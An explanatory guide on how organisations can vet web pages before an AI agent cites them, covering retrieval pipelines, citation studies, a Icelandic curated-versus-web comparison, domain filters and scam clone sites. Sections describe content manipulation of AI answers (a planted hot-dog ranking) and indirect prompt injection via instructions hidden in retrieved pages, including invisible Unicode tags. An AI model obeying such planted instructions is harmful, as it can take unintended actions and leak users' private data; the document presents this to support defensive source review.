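# Vetting web content before an AI agent may cite it

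## How an agent comes to cite a page, and where a review can intervene

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine, to carry out a task. Many agents answer questions by finding web pages, reading parts of them and writing a reply with links. An agent's source set is the pages, sites and stored copies it may retrieve and cite. Admission is the decision to add a page, a section of a site or a whole site to that set, with any limits attached. An organisation that gives its agent unrestricted web search has in effect admitted whatever the search engine returns.

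A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which stops at some date and comes without references. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first finds text relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer from that text. In Google's version, according to its guide for website owners, ranking systems retrieve pages from the search index, other systems go through the information on those pages, and the answer appears with links to pages that support it. The text can also come from a smaller collection that an organisation copied and indexed beforehand, or from a web search that runs while the user waits.

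### From the question to the citation

If a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, which is Google's example, the model may answer from its training without searching. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough.

If a search does run, it often involves several queries. Google's systems generate related queries alongside the user's own, such as one for the best lawn herbicides and another for removing weeds without chemicals. The sources can therefore differ from those a person would find by searching for the original question. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Of the domains the summaries cited, 29.8% did not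 appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. A reviewer who vets only the top results for likely questions will miss those sources.

After a search returns each result's address, title, date and some text, the agent may fetch the whole page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that returns the page's text, extracts text from PDFs and cuts off anything beyond a length that the developer can set. The tool does not support pages that JavaScript assembles in the browser, and it may return a cached copy older than the live page. The model can therefore receive different content from what a person sees at the same address. The tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, but these include addresses from earlier fetches, so one page can lead the agent to another.

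Many systems then split long pages into passages, which can separate, for example, a herbicide dose from the sentence that limits it to one kind of grass. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked word-for-word extracts in two open-source research agents for this problem. They found that 3.8% of the extracts in Nvidia's AI-Q and 6.4% of those in MS-Agent had lost context they needed.

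Ranking determines which passages the model reads. A common method represents the question and each passage as lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This measures similarity of subject matter, so a false passage about lawn weeds can rank as high as a true one. Search engines also use signals about a site's quality, which help most when many sites address the same question.

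Finally the model writes the answer and attaches citations. In Anthropic's search tool, each citation holds the address, the title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. Larger research agents add steps between the page and the cited sentence. One model summarises pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each stage on 20 research tasks. Summaries of a single document had the lowest error rates, 0.9% in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. In a third system, AI-Q, which summarised all the documents a query returned together, 62.0% of the sampled summary sentences had errors. These rates are rough, because the systems use different models and the automatic judge matched human annotators exactly on only 76% of 50 test sentences. Still, the gap is too wide for the judge's errors alone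 to explain. Two changes raised the share of claims that their citations support by 5%. One of them was to pass the orchestrator raw extracts instead of rewritten notes.

### The hot-dog experiment

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested how easily a falsehood could get into AI answers. He published an article on his personal website ranking the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, which does not exist. The other places went to invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. The work took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were presenting his ranking as fact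 within 24 hours.

Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews repeated the text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, though Gizmodo does not settle whether the model was more discerning or just slower. The subject was well chosen because hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists. The ranking step had few other pages to choose from, so a single page could dominate the topic.

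Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that put her in first place, but the chatbot she was trying to fool went on naming Germain. Germain suspects that the main reason was his own BBC report, which said the story was false but repeated it on a prominent site, and several blogs followed. This is a guess, since he cannot inspect the systems. If he is right, debunking a claim can strengthen it, at least in a system that counts mentions regardless of what they assert. The answers later changed. When Gizmodo asked, Google's summary said that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT, after some prompting, traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source.

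Businesses had found the method first. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* dates public reports of it to May 2025, when search specialists noticed that a company could call itself the best in its field on its own website and see AI Overviews repeat the claim. Germain also found health and financial examples, including a brand of cannabis gummies that AI answers described as free from side effects. Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reported in May 2026 that Google had changed its written rules to cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated results. Such a rule lets Google demote a page once it detects the abuse, but gives no assurance about a newly published page.

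### Three ways a cited answer fails

A wrong answer alone does not show what caused it. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after Full Fact had written about them. The cause could be bad pages, a model misreading good pages, or a model answering from training, and each needs a different remedy.

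One failure is the unsupported citation, where the page is real and may be excellent but does not back the sentence that cites it. Xu and colleagues broke their collection of summaries into 98,020 claims, compared each with the pages cited for it, and found 11.0% unsupported. No cited page mentioned the claim in 7.0% of cases, a cited page contradicted it in 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another in the rest. The researchers did not read social media and video pages. If every claim marked unsupported in the summaries that cited such pages were in fact sound, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. In an extreme form of this failure, the cited page does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of web addresses were fabricated across leading commercial models and research agents.

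Germain's experiment produced a faithful citation of a bad source. The AI tools reported what his page said, so checking their sentences against the page would not have caught the problem. Conversely, better sources alone are unlikely to reduce unsupported claims, according to Xu and colleagues, who found almost no correlation (about 0.045) between the credibility of the cited domains and the share of claims that the pages supported. Their credibility scores cover mainly news domains and matched only 60.5% of the citations, so the result is weak evidence about small personal sites. Even so, vetting sources and checking citations are separate jobs, and an organisation needs to do both.

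The third failure is indirect prompt injection, in which retrieved content contains text worded as an instruction to the AI system reading it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated it early on against Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion tools. It works because the developer's instructions and the retrieved page reach the model as one stretch of natural language. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), many applications cannot reliably separate the two. A sentence on a web page that tells AI systems to ignore other sources may therefore work as a command. If the agent can also open pages or use other tools, an injection can cause unintended actions and leak private information.

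Human readers may never notice such text. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of Unicode tags, which software processes but does not display. The agent only has to read the page, not cite it, for the instruction to take effect. Admission therefore has to cover everything the agent may retrieve, including pages that never appear in a list of links.

### Four points where a review can stand

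A reviewer can approve a whole domain, a single page or a stored snapshot, or can place a check at the moment of answering.

Domain review takes the least effort per page, and common tools support it. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes lists of allowed or blocked domains that a developer attaches to search and fetch. A reviewer can find out who runs a site and how it has behaved in the past, but does not see the individual pages. It is also easy to misjudge which addresses an entry covers. An entry for a domain includes its subdomains. An entry for one section of a site, such as a blog, works in Anthropic's search tool but never matches in its fetch tool, so a developer cannot use it to allow fetching from only that section. Reviewers can also mistake a lookalike address for the real one, because a Cyrillic letter can replace a Latin one with no visible difference.

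A reputable domain can still contain bad pages. Google's spam policies describe medical sites that host casino advertising, hackers who add new pages without visibly changing the existing ones, and buyers who use a former school's expired domain for gambling. Germain's domain might well have passed a domain review, since it was the genuine site of a working BBC journalist. A domain list also can't keep up with the range of sites that open search returns. The summaries that Xu and colleagues collected cited 7,479 different hosts in 40 days, and 4,212 of those hosts appeared only once.

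Page review would probably have stopped him. Anyone reading the article would have seen that he ranked himself first in a contest that no other source mentioned. A page reviewer can judge the author, the purpose and the evidence, but has to read every page and cannot be sure that the agent will receive the same text. The page may change the next day. Its owner may use cloaking, which shows one version to people and another to search engines, or may hide words in white type on a white background.

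A snapshot is a copy of the page stored when someone fetched or approved it. It closes that gap if the reviewer inspects the extracted text and the agent then uses the same copy. The reviewer can see hidden words, provided the viewing software displays every character, and can also spot missing tables or a truncated ending. The copy also preserves evidence of what the page said. Xu and colleagues could match only about 48% of claims in their climate category to the cited pages, largely because weather sites had updated their figures between the AI summary and the researchers' visit. A copy stored at the time of the answer would have settled those cases. However, a snapshot cannot show a later correction or withdrawal. An automatic cache, like the one in Anthropic's fetch tool, is no substitute because nobody has reviewed its contents.

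The user's question, the retrieved passage and the finished sentence are all available together only when the agent answers. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a method that fits this stage, although it is meant for evaluation. Software extracts each claim and its citation from a report, fetches the cited source and scores the pair on three measures. This kind of check can catch unsupported sentences and dead addresses. It can also apply stricter rules to risky subjects, and Google says it sets a higher standard for sources on questions where information quality is critical. But the check has only seconds to run, usually with no person involved, and it tests whether the answer matches the page, not whether the page is accurate, so Germain's ranking would have passed.

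### The questions a review asks

Whichever point the reviewer chooses, the same questions apply, in this order:

1. Who controls what the page says, and who inside the agent's own organisation answers for using it? The first is the publisher, the second the internal owner.
2. Which audience did the publisher write for, including its country, profession, product version and level of knowledge?
3. What is the page's factual status: a current rule, a news report, an opinion, a draft, satire, a retracted text?
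4. Does the publisher have authority on this particular kind of claim?
5. Does the text contain instructions aimed at an AI system?
6. Does the page still describe how things are now? This is its currency.

Ownership is the first check because a reviewer who does not know who controls a page can hardly judge its purpose or authority. Germain's page passes this check but fails later ones. He wrote it to see what AI tools would do with it, he made up its claims, and he had no authority to certify himself as the winner. The page worked without hidden commands, so a scan for injected instructions would have found nothing wrong.

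Until every question about a page is answered, the reviewer can keep it in quarantine, where reviewers can see it but the agent cannot cite it. The reviewer checks last whether the page is current, because that answer goes out of date. An edit, a change of publisher or a retraction is a review trigger, which reopens the admission decision. The reviewer may then need to check again who owns the page.

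## Choosing between a reviewed collection and open web search

An organisation can limit the agent to pages that people have read and approved in advance, or it can let the agent search the open web. With a reviewed collection, the agent can answer only the questions those pages cover. Open search finds something on almost any subject, but much of it comes from publishers that nobody in the organisation has looked at. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same questions, for a public information service in Iceland that was about to reopen.

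### How the Icelandic comparison worked

The service, Evrópuvefur, answers questions about the European Union in Icelandic. The University of Iceland runs it with government funding and editorial independence. It had been largely dormant since 2013, and the university was reviving it for the referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether Iceland should resume talks about joining the EU.

Its archive holds 742 answers that 87 contributors wrote between 2011 and 2013 and editors approved at the time. The reviewed collection consisted of the about 670 answers relevant to the EU. In collection mode, software picked the articles closest in meaning to the question and passed them to one of Google's Gemini models, with instructions to rely on those articles and to indicate when they didn't contain enough information. In web mode, the model ran its own searches and chose which pages to cite. Its prompt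 listed almost 100 trusted domains, with instructions to prefer them to blogs, opinion columns and social media.

The service was not yet open and had no real users' questions to test, so the researchers had a language model write 287 questions from material on esbvaktin.is, an independent fact-checking project that a doctoral student at the university had built to follow the referendum debate. The list of trusted domains came from the same project. The system answered every question in both modes, producing 574 answers. Five paid reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, took answers from a shared queue for about eight weeks. They produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers, 262 from the collection and 187 from the web.

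The reviewers marked each answer against seven yes/no criteria, including whether it addressed the question, was accurate, read well in Icelandic and needed only minor edits before publication. They also flagged individual sources they thought unfit to cite. They could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but could flag an article in the collection only as outdated, because it had already passed editorial review.

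### Web search covered more, and its sources were worse

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers (35%) and in 16 of the 262 answers from the collection (6%). The gap means little because nobody asked the reviewers whether they trusted the Evrópuvefur articles, but the web figure is useful by itself. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The searches mostly found pages on the right subject, but many were opinion pieces or came from partisan outlets.

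Web search addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% for the collection. On the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both modes, web search alone addressed 82 and the collection alone addressed 8. The archive ends in 2013, so it has little on a debate held in 2026. Of the collection answers that failed this criterion, 87% included a statement that the archive held too little material. The scoring counts these answers as failures, but they are more useful than a guess to someone deciding how to vote.

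Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers thought 87% of those from the collection were publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. Accuracy was 89% for the collection and 85% for the web, which is not a significant difference. This comparison favors the collection because it leaves out the questions that the collection could not answer.

The quality of an answer's writing was a poor guide to the quality of its sources. Reviewers said that 73% of the web answers with a flagged source read well, compared with 83% of the others, and that 90% and 93%, respectively, addressed the question. Neither difference is statistically significant. Einarsson and colleagues' conclusion that fluency carries no signal about the sources is slightly too strong, because the flagged answers also scored a little lower on scope and on freedom from invented content, and a larger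 sample might confirm small differences. Still, a screen that relied on fluency would pass nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers. The reviewers' overall verdict distinguished the two groups much better, with 47% of flagged answers judged publishable compared with 81% of the rest. But the reviewers gave that verdict while inspecting the sources, so it does not show what an editor could tell from the text alone.

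### From flagged citations to affected answers

The 187 web answers cited 1,088 sources, or 5.8 per answer on average. With 110 flags, reviewers objected to about 10% of citations. That sounds tolerable until one counts answers instead, since an answer with several citations has several chances to include a bad one. If each citation has a probability *p* of drawing a flag, independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one flag among *n* citations is

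1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.90^5.8 ≈ 0.46.

If flags were independent, about 46% of answers would therefore have had at least one. The observed share was 35%, with an average of 1.7 flags in each affected answer, so the flags clustered. Some of the difference may arise because answers had unequal numbers of citations, which lowers the expected share even without clustering. A strict reviewer may also flag several sources in one answer. The subject probably matters too, since the share of web answers with a flagged source ranged from 25% to 58% across the six question types, although the highest figure, for comparisons with other countries, is based on few answers.

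Because web search's failures cluster by subject, a team can sample answers by subject to find where it does badly and build up its collection there first. Repeated citations also reduce the work, since a reviewer could have covered all 1,088 citations by reading the 442 different pages they led to.

### How far the results can be trusted

Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six. That is too few to estimate how often a second expert would have agreed. The 35% is therefore the share of answers in which at least one reviewer objected to a source. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an answer was publishable only 63% of the time.

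The reviewers had to open each answer's sources, so they could also see which mode had produced it, and they may have been gentler on the university's own articles. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that experts in EU affairs might lean towards the EU, and the most-flagged news outlet was Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership. The researchers asked for judgements on editorial grounds rather than on an outlet's position, but they cannot rule out that the experts' own views influenced the flags.

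The 48.5% coverage figure should not serve as an estimate for reviewed collections in general. The study covers one service, one language and one political question, and a model wrote the test questions. Nobody had updated the archive for 13 years, and a maintained collection would presumably have covered more of the debate.

### Trying the collection first

An organisation can use both. Einarsson and colleagues propose adding Evrópuvefur's own articles to the preferred sources for web search, because reviewers had noticed answers based on web results when the archive had a better article. A stricter design would search the collection first and use the web only when the collection lacks an adequate answer.

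The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. A statement that the archive held too little material appeared in 70% of collection answers, including many that reviewers accepted as addressing the question. Suppose software sent every question whose answer contained that statement to the web, where 35% of answers would again contain a source that a reviewer would flag. The share across all questions would be 0.70 × 0.35, or about 25%. That is only slightly better than 35%, and the way to lower it further is to fill the gaps in the collection so that fewer questions reach the web. The software would also miss the failed answers without such a statement, about 13% of the failures.

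Queries that still go to the web need another control. Developers can list trusted sites in the prompt, enforce a domain filter, label approved content, or change how the system ranks pages.

### A trusted list in the prompt

To find out what the list of trusted domains contributed, Einarsson and colleagues ran the 287 questions through web search twice more, once with the full prompt and once without the section on choosing sources, which included the list. The section raised the share of citations that went to listed domains from 12% (of 1,330) to 21% (of 1,183), but about four in five citations still went elsewhere.

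Many of those other citations may have been good. The list omitted RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, so a link to RÚV counted as off-list. The experiment measures whether citations came from the list, and no expert reviewed the cited sources.

More worryingly, the same runs suggest that a single test may not predict which outlets a system will cite later. The system never cited RÚV in the 287 web answers prepared for expert review, but in the experiment it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The model, questions and search tool were the same. The researchers identify two differences: the runs took place a few days apart, and the experiment collected citations in a structured format instead of extracting them from free text. If such small changes can alter which outlets appear, a team has to repeat its source checks whenever it changes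 the configuration.

### An enforced domain filter

The model cannot control a domain filter, the allow list or block list that a developer attaches to a search tool. The filter's limits differ considerably between providers.

According to OpenAI's *Web search*, developers can list up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones, but only in the Responses API, the company's current interface for building applications. Anthropic accepts either kind of list but returns an error if a request contains both. An administrator can also restrict domains for the whole organisation. Developers can exclude domains in Google's standard search grounding for Gemini. Google's *EnterpriseWebSearch* describes a version for businesses that can also block suspected phishing sites above a chosen level of confidence. A separate Google search tool for custom agents has a list of "preferred" domains and, despite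 the name, returns results only from that list. xAI, which makes the Grok models, allows only five entries. *Perplexity Search*, from the software project TanStack, documents a limit of 20 entries for the search company Perplexity. Each entry can be a whole top-level domain, so one entry could cover every address ending in .gov.

| Search tool | Allow list | Block list | Both in one request |
|---|---|---|---|
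| OpenAI | Up to 100 domains | Up to 100 domains | Described as alternatives, though a code example sets both |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google, standard Gemini grounding | None documented | Yes | Not applicable |
| Google, tool for custom agents | Up to 20 domains | Up to 2,000 domains | Yes, and the block list takes precedence |
| xAI | Up to 5 domains | Up to 5 domains | No |
| Perplexity, as documented by TanStack | Up to 20 entries | Up to 20 entries | No |

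The Icelandic list would just fit within OpenAI's limit, but not within allow lists capped at 20 or five entries. An entry normally covers subdomains, so a developer can shorten the list. For example, the single entry europa.eu would cover all 19 entries for EU institutions.

A block list excludes only sites that someone already knows to be bad, so it does not stop a site that appeared yesterday. Thomas Germain's hot-dog article would have passed any block list that did not name his personal website, but an allow list would have stopped it. An allow list also reduces coverage. If the Icelandic team had enforced its list, the tool would have excluded the pages behind roughly four-fifths of the citations in the experiment, including RÚV's. The model might have found good replacements on the listed sites, or it might have declined to answer as often as it did with the archive. The researchers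 did not test this.

Domain filters are also coarse. Reviewers flagged several articles on Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, as untrustworthy, and all of them were opinion pieces by outside contributors. Vísir keeps such pieces in a separate section, but a filter could exclude that section and keep the news only if it accepts URL paths and the site's URLs follow the same division.

Developers should check that a filter works. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that blocked domains still appeared among the sources consulted in 13 of 213 tests (6%). This is one person's report on one model, but the check is easy because OpenAI's tool can return the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list it cites. Software can compare that list with the filter and hold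 back any answer that used a source the filter should have excluded.

### A "vetted" label

Labelling keeps unreviewed sources in the answer but shows readers which sources somebody has approved. Moveworks' *Vetted Content* describes this approach in the company's workplace assistant. An administrator marks a file or help article as vetted and decides how long that status lasts. The assistant then puts the part of its answer based on vetted sources in a separate section at the top, followed by the part based on other sources. In search results, vetted items carry a badge and get a small ranking boost, but relevance still decides most of the order.

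The expiry date is sensible because, without one, content tends to stay approved after it becomes outdated. The rule on who may approve content is weaker. Moveworks lets anyone with access to its setup portal mark content as vetted, though it advises choosing material that the right team owns and keeps current. The badge is only as reliable as the review behind it, which readers cannot see. The system also can label only files and articles it has already indexed, not a page that a live search has just found.

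A label protects readers only if they notice it and act on it. Einarsson and colleagues list the effect of such signals on users' trust and checking habits as a question for future research. Until someone has measured that effect, an organisation should not rely on labels to offset bad sources, especially when an agent acts on what it reads without showing a person the answer.

### Ranking by similarity and reliability

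Ordinary retrieval ranks passages by how closely they match the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply that similarity by a weight for the type of source:

score = similarity × reliability weight.

When someone asks about a drug interaction, a forum post might match the question with a similarity of 0.82 and official guidance with 0.70. The forum post would come first if results were ranked by similarity alone. If forums have a weight of 0.5 and official guidance has a weight of 1.0, the forum post scores 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 and the guidance scores 0.70 × 1.0 = 0.70, so the guidance comes first. With these weights, a forum post must be more than twice as similar as the guidance to outrank it. No forum post could outrank guidance that matches at 0.70, because similarity on this scale cannot exceed 1. But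 if the search finds no official page, the forum post still comes first, because weighting reorders the candidates without removing any.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose their weights by judgement, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for government sources down to 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They tested the method on 120 health documents and ten questions. Ten of the documents were false or misleading texts they wrote on subjects similar to those of the questions. For each question, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reordered them by weighted score and kept the top five.

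Precision at five, the share of the top five results that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from an average of 2.4 relevant documents to 3.6. The researchers defined relevance by subject, regardless of source type, so a reliability weight could raise precision only if the relevant documents in this collection tended to come from the highly rated types. That may not be true of other collections.

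The planted documents are the better test of vetting, and their share of the top five fell only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28. The share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Every question still had at least one planted document in its top five. With only ten questions and no significance test, the change could be due to chance.

Even this result depends on correct labels. The planted texts were labelled accurately, as AI-generated or user-generated, and so received low weights. An attacker who passed off a false text as a government document would gain from the weighting. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge this, and found mislabelled documents harder to suppress. A reviewer should therefore find out who controls a page before assigning its source type, and never copy the type from the page's own description. Weighting then helps to choose among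 sources already admitted, but it is a poor substitute for deciding whether to admit them.

### When good sites keep crawlers out

All these controls assume that the search tool can reach good pages. Many publishers now refuse AI systems, usually by listing unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) examined whether reputable sites refuse more often than misinformation sites. They checked 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by the independent organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, for rules against 63 AI crawlers.

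Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share rose from 23% to nearly 60% for reputable sites and from 4.6% to 9.2% for misinformation sites.

These figures do not show that AI answers draw on worse sources as a result. Many of the rules apply to crawlers that gather training data, and barring those crawlers does not necessarily affect live search. Other rules can affect live answers. In May 2025, about 45% of the reputable sites barred ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages on a user's behalf. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check whether crawlers obeyed the rules, and the ratings cover mainly English-language sites.

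The difference was much smaller for active blocking, where a site refuses to serve a page to a visitor identifying itself as an AI crawler. About 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to block Anthropic's ClaudeBot this way. For a second Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The two groups differ mostly in their stated wishes about crawling, so the effect of that difference depends on how far each AI company respects those wishes.

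A team that sets up an allow list should therefore test whether its search tool can read each site on the list, because a trusted publisher that blocks the tool adds nothing to the source set. With a reviewed collection, the team can ask the publisher for permission or pay for a licence, which an agent cannot do while answering a question. Sites can also be missing for reasons other than blocking. RÚV was missing from the Icelandic service's web answers, although the same search tool cited it 100 times in the experiment.

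### Who decides what is on the list

An approved list gives whoever maintains it the power to decide what users will hear. Einarsson and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and think this power is uncomfortable for a public body to hold and in tension with open access to information. They also find it unclear whether an AI provider should judge sources at all, when people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy.

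The list in their own prompt shows that the worry is practical. It came from one doctoral student's project, which relied partly on a language model. It left out the national broadcaster but included the website of European Movement Ireland, which works to strengthen Ireland's connection with the EU, under reputable news outlets. Such choices matter in a service about an EU referendum, even if nobody intended a bias.

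Open search does not avoid the problem. Using a national survey of media audiences, the researchers found that the Icelandic news outlets cited in the reviewed system's web answers had readers who leaned to the right of the population. In the later experiment, the outlets' combined readership matched the population. Nobody at the university chose either mix. Even when the prompt included the list of trusted domains, it only weakly influenced citations, so a search engine and a model mostly chose the sources. Critics can read the list, but it explains little of what the system cited. An enforced list would at least show which sites the service may use, and critics could ask its author to change it.

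Disclosure is the easiest reply to put into practice. An organisation can publish its list, give the reason for each decision and show users which sources an answer is based on. Einarsson and colleagues printed their full list, so outsiders can see that RÚV is missing. Disclosure makes mistakes and favouritism easier to challenge, though it does not reduce the maintainer's power.

Under independent labelling, a body separate from the one that answers the questions would judge which sources are trustworthy. An organisation could then combine several ratings so that no single rater had a veto. The labelling body would still have to define trustworthiness and would have its own blind spots. Evrópuvefur in effect borrowed an outside rating when it adopted esbvaktin.is's list, including its omissions.

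Users could also choose for themselves, before they ask a question, which domains or kinds of source a search may use. Few mainstream systems offer this to the public today, although the filters available to developers show that it is technically simple. This option suits contested political questions, where a user may reasonably want to hear from one side or both, but it is less suitable for questions about drug doses, because a user who could pick the right sources would hardly need the service. For such questions, the organisation has to select the sources itself and take responsibility for the selection.

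## Owner: who controls the page and who answers for using it

An organisation that chooses its own sources needs to know who publishes each one and to name an internal owner who answers for using it. The publisher can correct or withdraw the text, or sell the site, without telling anyone who relies on it. The internal owner usually can't change an outside page, but can stop the agent from using it.

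Each source needs a named publisher and a named internal owner who answers for its use. A reviewer who doesn't know the publisher has nobody to ask about an error and can't tell whether a new version comes from the same people as the old one. Without an internal owner, nobody handles complaints about the source, and it stays approved by default. An organisation's own pages need a named publisher and owner too. The personnel department might publish the rules on parental leave while another team runs the agent that quotes them, and that team will hear about a change only if someone is responsible for telling them.

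Microsoft's *Knowledge sources summary*, part of the documentation for its agent-building tool Copilot Studio, warns that people who add a source might not control how its information changes. It advises them to tell users to treat the answers with caution. That is reasonable, but users still need someone to report mistakes to.

### Finding out who controls a page

A reviewer can start with the address. The registered domain is the part that somebody has paid to register, such as example.com or example.co.uk. Its holder controls every name that ends in it, so the holder of example.com also controls shop.example.com. But whoever registered shop-uk.com controls example.shop-uk.com, even though that address begins with "example".

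This check identifies the domain's holder, but the holder may let strangers publish there. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that when someone asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link led to an imitation of the bank's site on Google Sites, a free hosting service. The registered domain was google.com, but Google had not written the page. On a hosting service or blog platform, the publisher is normally the account holder, so the reviewer has to find out who that is.

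The same distinction affects what an approval covers. Microsoft says that a Copilot Studio agent given fabrikam.com, the address of a fictional company, can also use www.fabrikam.com and news.fabrikam.com, while an agent given www.fabrikam.com can't use the news subdomain. A reviewer who has checked only the main site should enter the narrower address, in case another company runs one of the subdomains.

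Next, the reviewer should look for a legal name with a postal address or company number. *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a statement from National Trading Standards, a consumer protection body for England and Wales, recommends looking for registered company details. These details show only which organisation the page claims to represent. Tom's Guide points out that some fake shops copy customer service information and entire layouts from real businesses. The reviewer should therefore look the company up in an official register and contact it through details found elsewhere. An email to an address at the page's own domain will reach whoever controls the domain now, even if they bought it last week.

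Anyone can look up a domain's registration record through the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), the successor to WHOIS. The record usually gives the creation date, the expiry date and the registrar (the company that handles the registration), but it often omits the holder's name. A creation date from last month is a warning if the site claims to be the long-standing home of an old company, though honest sites can be new too. An old date is only limited evidence of a long-standing owner, because a domain can be sold without its creation date changing. An ordinary security certificate, which is behind the padlock in a browser, shows only that the connection goes to whoever controls the domain, even if that is a scammer.

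If an address that a company is known to control redirects visitors to the candidate site, the company has probably chosen that site. A redirect from the candidate site to the company proves nothing, because anyone can register a name and point it at a bank's real website, then later remove the redirect and put up a page of their own. The reviewer should approve the final address, not the one that led to it. Copilot Studio avoids the problem by excluding both a site that redirects to another top-level site and the site it redirects to.

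The most reliable way to check who controls a page is to find a link to it on a page that the claimed organisation is already known to control. An impostor can link to the real organisation but can't normally make it link back. The check can still mislead if the organisation's page is old and the linked domain has since changed hands, or if a visitor posted the link in a comment. It is also circular if the reviewer found the organisation's page through the same search that produced the page being vetted. A regulator's register or an existing contract is a more independent starting point.

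### The Russell & Bromley clones

Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026. The retailer Next acquired it, and the brand no longer had its own official website. The Guardian reported that Ask Silver, a free scam-checking service, then found ChatGPT linking to copies of the missing site. According to TechSpot, someone who asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags might receive a list of styles and prices, with some links leading to clones that took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. Anna Jones of Ask Silver told The Guardian that the scammers seemed to be exploiting the site's absence, since customers would keep searching for the brand.

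Several of the ownership checks would have been unreliable here. National Trading Standards lists four of the cloned domains. Three added words such as "officials" or "london" to the company's name, but the fourth was just the name with hyphens, which looks plausible. Company details copied from the old site would have matched a real entry in the company register. The creation date would have been a strong warning only if the scammers had registered the domain after the insolvency.

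With no Russell & Bromley site to start from, a reviewer should have looked for confirmation on Next's website. If Next named no separate site for the brand, the reviewer should have rejected every candidate, because even the most convincing one would have been fake.

National Trading Standards says that criminals are "poisoning" AI models by planting malicious documents in their training data. Jones had told The Guardian only that this might have happened. Web search could explain the case without poisoning, because a clone in ChatGPT's search index can turn up in an answer. OpenAI said that it had removed the sites from that index, which fits this simpler explanation. The cause matters because vetting can keep a clone out of the source set but can't remove what a model learned in training.

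Meanwhile, Next was trying to get the clones taken down. An organisation with its own agent shouldn't wait for a brand owner to succeed, because the organisation's internal owner can remove the source the same day.

### The Podqi test

In November 2026, The Verge reported a broader test by Podqi, a company that protects brands' intellectual property. In September, Podqi had asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions about 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives examples of the questions, such as which websites are best for buying a brand and what its regional websites are. The three chatbots gave 6,795 answers in total. A site that Podqi classed as risky appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

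These rates cover more than fraud. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) reports that the risky category included imitations and shops selling counterfeits, but also former brand domains that someone else had registered and dead sites that anyone could buy. Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* reports that Podqi examined 4,437 domains and classed 718 as risky, of which 351 were fraudulent and 367, slightly more than half, were inactive.

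The count of answers with a risky site includes those where the chatbot mentioned the site to warn against it. Of these answers, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% contained a warning. About 9% of all answers contained a risky site, so roughly 5% of all answers (0.09 × 0.57) recommended one.

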